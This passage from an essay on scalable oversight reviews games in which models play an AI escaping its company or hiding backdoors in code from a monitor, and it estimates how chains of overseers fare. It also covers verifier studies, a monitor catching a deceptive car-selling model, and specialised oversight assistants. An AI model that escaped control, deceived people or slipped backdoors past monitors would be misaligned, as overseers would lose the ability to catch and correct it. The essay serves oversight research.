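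The third game, Wargames, takes place at a fictional company that is close to building a very powerful AI. One model plays that AI and tries to gain trust and escape, while another plays the company's monitor. In each of five simulated months, both submit a list of actions to a third model, the narrator, which writes what happens and at the end decides whether the AI escaped. Greater capability improved the monitor's results but barely improved the escapee's.

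The fourth game, Backdoor Code, gave the most worrying result. The overseer began with an advantage, but its slope was nearly flat and the other side's was steep. A sufficiently capable model would therefore be better at hiding a fault in a program than at finding one. However, the stronger models only produced working entries more often; they weren't better at getting those entries past the overseer. Once nearly every model can produce working entries, the slope may flatten, so extending it to much stronger models could be too pessimistic.

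In two of the four games, m_H was close to zero, meaning that the overseer's opponent barely improved. This is the study's most favorable result for an overseer, but it does not show where the overseer starts, and an overseer that starts far behind stays behind even if its opponent never improves.

### Chains of overseers

An overseer who can't handle a much stronger model directly might work in stages, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger successor, as in the plans for automating safety research. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. If both slopes are 1 and the chain has n equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is

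P(n) = [1 + 10^((D − Δ + Δ/n)/400)]^(−n).

The general gap Δ is how much more capable the final model is than the first overseer. The domain gap D is how far ahead the final model is in the game, where position counts as well as capability. If the general gap is 400 points and the domain gap is 0, the final model is much more capable, but the first overseer's position exactly makes up for the difference.

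| Steps | Overseer's lead in each match | Chance of winning each match | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 360 | 89% | 31% |

The second step helps because it halves the capability gap that each overseer faces. The overseer in each match then keeps 200 points of its 400-point head start, and winning two matches at 76% each is more likely than winning one at 50%. Further steps keep shrinking the gap, but by less each time. Even with no gap, the overseer would win only 91% of the time, because its head start is only 400 points. Each extra step also adds another chance to fail, and after two steps this lowers the overall chance of success more than the smaller gap raises it.

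Engels and colleagues proved that when the overseer's position gives it no advantage, overseeing in a single step is always better than splitting the job into several. With a domain gap of 400 points, for example, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time. When the game strongly favours the overseer, more steps are worthwhile, and the best number approaches Δ ln(10)/400, where Δ is the general capability gap. For a gap of 1,500 points, that is about nine steps.

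They also estimated the chance of success in their own games, using the measured slopes and the best number of steps for each:

| Game | Who gains more from capability | Estimated success of a chain across a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Overseen model | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

Each figure is the calculated chance that a whole chain succeeds, not a win rate from actual matches, and it falls further as the final model gets stronger. Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. Wargames has the lowest figure even though its slopes favour the overseer, which suggests that the overseer starts a long way behind. In Backdoor Code, the best number of steps rises to two as the gap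 widens and then falls back to one, because the stronger overseers in a long chain would be at a disadvantage even against equals.

For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US safety standard that allows a nuclear reactor less than one chance in 10,000 of core damage each year. They also consider what happens if developers have to repeat the whole process and a single failure means permanent loss of control. If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of still being in control falls to a half after

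ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

attempts. That is about 69 attempts if p is 1%, but fewer than seven if it is 10%.

### How far to trust the estimates

The percentages are much less reliable than the method. The 14 models scored between 1,103 and 1,377 on Chatbot Arena, so the largest gap was 274 points, and the percentages for a 400-point gap come from extending the straight lines beyond the data. The experiments ran from February to April 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of 2026. Chatbot Arena also measures which answers people prefer, so a model can score higher by becoming more likeable without becoming more capable.

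The models misbehaved because the prompts told them to, and a model that describes an escape in a story may not be able to carry one out. The narrator in Wargames also repeated story elements, such as a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, whom it introduced in 12% of the transcripts for the AI to manipulate. Stronger models may have escaped no more often than weaker ones partly because the stories followed similar lines whichever model was playing.

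The chain calculation multiplies the overseer's chances of winning at each step, which is correct only if the steps are independent. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems' outputs may be more correlated than people's, so successive overseers could miss the same fault. The calculation also assumes that a win produces a trustworthy successor, but an overseer that catches a model cheating must still retrain or replace it before the chain can continue.

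Still, the argument about slopes and head starts doesn't depend on these numbers. A developer could repeat the measurements with current models and a realistic monitoring task to learn whether its monitors are gaining on the models they oversee or falling behind.

### When a stronger checker helps

More recent work suggests that m_G, the benefit an overseer gets from being more capable, depends heavily on the task. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. The second model, the verifier, doesn't say whether the answer is right. The researchers instead calculate how improbable the verifier finds it:

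score = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t),

where T is the number of text fragments in the answer and p_t is the probability that the verifier gives to fragment t. If an answer has two fragments and the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the score is 10. If it gives both 0.5, the score is 2. A high score is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

This can expose an error that the first model makes with complete confidence, which measures of its own uncertainty would miss. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the scores separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty and 0.5 for guessing.

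On MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found that the method did not clearly work better when the verifier was much more accurate than the model it checked. The correlation between the accuracy gap and the AUROC was 0.12, and a correlation at least that large would arise by chance 71% of the time. Pairs with a gap of six percentage points did as well as pairs with a gap of 47. The best results came from models of similar size but from different families, probably because they made different mistakes.

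On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer choices, the correlation was 0.63. Pairs with a large gap had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small gap. This is probably because a verifier needs some knowledge of the right fact to recognize a wrong one as suspicious. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, showed no significant trend.

A correlation as strong as the one on TriviaQA would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but with three tests, the chance of at least one this strong is about 9%. The study used small models, with at most 8 billion weights, and in every pair the verifier was at least as accurate as the model it checked. It therefore shows that a verifier doesn't always need a large lead, but not that a weaker model can check a stronger one. In the most evenly matched pair, where the verifier led by one percentage point on TriviaQA,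 the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

On the mathematics problems, having the verifier answer the question itself and comparing the two answers worked much better than using the scores, with an average AUROC of 0.90 against 0.62. But this requires redoing the work, which an overseer who is worse at the task can't do reliably.

There is also evidence that extra capability can stop helping a verifier. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that how easily a language model detects errors depends partly on the capability of the model that made them. Larger verifiers didn't help in some situations, including when they judged strong models' answers and when problems were very easy or very hard. These results resemble the plateaus in the Elo model, and they suggest that an overseer may not be able to keep up with stronger models just by using a larger verifier.

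A reliable warning helps only if the person or model receiving it can act on it. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) simulated the sale of a used car whose seller had instructions to hide a failing transmission. A monitor with 2 billion parameters read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer when it found deception. One buyer walked away from about 8% of negotiations without warnings and 41% with them. Even with warnings, the weakest buyer, facing a much larger seller model, accepted a deal more often than not. The study covered only one scenario and reported no significance tests, but it suggests that an overseer can have the relevant fact and still be talked out of using it.

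### Assistants trained only for oversight

In the Elo model, an overseer's skill depends on its general capability. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of Transluce, argues that developers can break this link by training models specifically for oversight. A specialised assistant could then have a high rating as an overseer and a low one for everything else.

Steinhardt argues that ordinary chatbots, used as assistants, won't be better than people at oversight until AI systems are better than people in general, and by then it will be too late. Models are also uneven, so they will do some tasks better than they can help anyone check them. But AI has improved fastest where training data is most plentiful, as in programming and mathematics, and Steinhardt thinks oversight can have plentiful data too. Every model produces an enormous supply of transcripts and activations to learn from. Because many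 failures are easier to confirm than to find, developers can also reward an assistant for correct answers at a very large scale.

Steinhardt also sees a social benefit. If good oversight doesn't require the most capable models, people outside the leading AI companies can do it without the conflict of interest of judging a system they built. His colleague Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, likewise describes training specialised agents on safety data so that oversight can keep pace with capability.

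Steinhardt's main evidence is a model with 8 billion weights that explains what individual neurons do. A neuron here is a unit inside a network that produces one activation for each fragment of text. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, trained this explainer as follows:

1. They collected the passages of text on which each neuron was most active.
2. A language model proposed several descriptions of what these passages had in common, such as "terms related to reinforcement learning".
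3. A second model, the simulator, read each description and used it to predict the neuron's activity on new passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predictions and the real activity, with 1 as a perfect score.
4. They trained an explainer on the descriptions that scored best.

Describing what a neuron does is hard, but the descriptions are easy to grade because the predictions made from them can be checked against the neuron's actual activations. An earlier method depended on the general capability of the model writing the explanations. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* found that more capable models wrote better explanations, but that even GPT-4's were worse than people's. A year later, Choi and colleagues replaced that method with one whose descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert, and did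 better on 75 of 100 neurons. Describing all 458,752 neurons of this kind in a small Llama model cost about 5 cents per neuron.

The evidence for specialisation is weaker than it first appears. Steinhardt has described the small explainer as outperforming GPT-4, which is probably at least ten times larger, but Choi and colleagues report a comparison with GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model whose size OpenAI hasn't published. The small explainer also owed much of its performance to a specially trained version of GPT-4o-mini, because it learned from the best descriptions that version wrote. It then improved on that version only slightly. The trained GPT-4o-mini, rather than the small explainer, beat the human expert, and it had 25 attempts at each neuron while the expert had about three.

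Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may learn to use patterns in the descriptions that mean nothing to a person. An explainer trained on the simulator's scores could then produce descriptions that predict activity well but don't help anyone understand the model. Still, the result shows that special training can make a small model good at a narrow part of oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) similarly notes that many researchers have improved a strong model in some respect with feedback from small, specialised verifiers.

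All of these cases depend on answers that somebody or something can confirm, but overseers most need help where nobody can confirm the answers. An assistant can't learn by trial and error to spot deliberately poor safety research, or cheating that fools expert programmers, if nobody can tell it when it was right. Steinhardt proposes that such properties should break down into simpler ones that people can verify. A good enough assistant could learn each of the simpler concepts and how they fit together, and so follow reasoning that no one could check directly.

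Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough for the fuzzy tasks in safety research, because existing methods for breaking tasks down have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. The alternative is to train an assistant on tasks people can check and hope it does equally well on tasks they can't check, but nobody can confirm that it does by looking at the results.

One open problem Steinhardt himself lists is how to evaluate assistants when human judgement is unreliable. He suggests measuring whether people who have used an assistant can answer probing questions about the system they are overseeing. As with the observer described earlier, this test works for questions researchers can settle by running the system, but not for whether the system would seize power if it had a real opportunity.

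An assistant might also grade ordinary work very well but still be fooled by a model that is trying to deceive it, especially if developers train the model against the assistant's verdicts. Using the assistant only for audits reduces that risk but gives up much of its potential benefit. Steinhardt is somewhat reassured that specialised assistants are small, which he thinks makes them less likely to develop strange motives.

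Even a successful programme of specialised training has to advance quickly enough. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) studies this as a race between two quantities, AI capability A and oversight ability S. In one example, oversight improves at the rate

dS/dt = θA/S,

where θ is the share of AI labour that goes to oversight. Dividing by S means that each advance makes the next one harder. The share θ is 1 − 1/√A, so 90% of the labour goes to oversight when A is 100, and 99% when A is 10,000. This diverts enough labour to prevent a runaway explosion in capability, which instead grows at a steady exponential rate. Oversight still falls behind, because S ends up growing only as fast as the square root of A. Each time capability becomes 100 times greater, oversight ability becomes about ten times greater.

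The mathematical example uses chosen numbers, and nobody has measured how quickly oversight research gets harder. It also assumes that the ratio of S to A is what matters, which may not be true of a check that works however capable the AI becomes. If the ratio does matter, a large budget for oversight won't be enough on its own.
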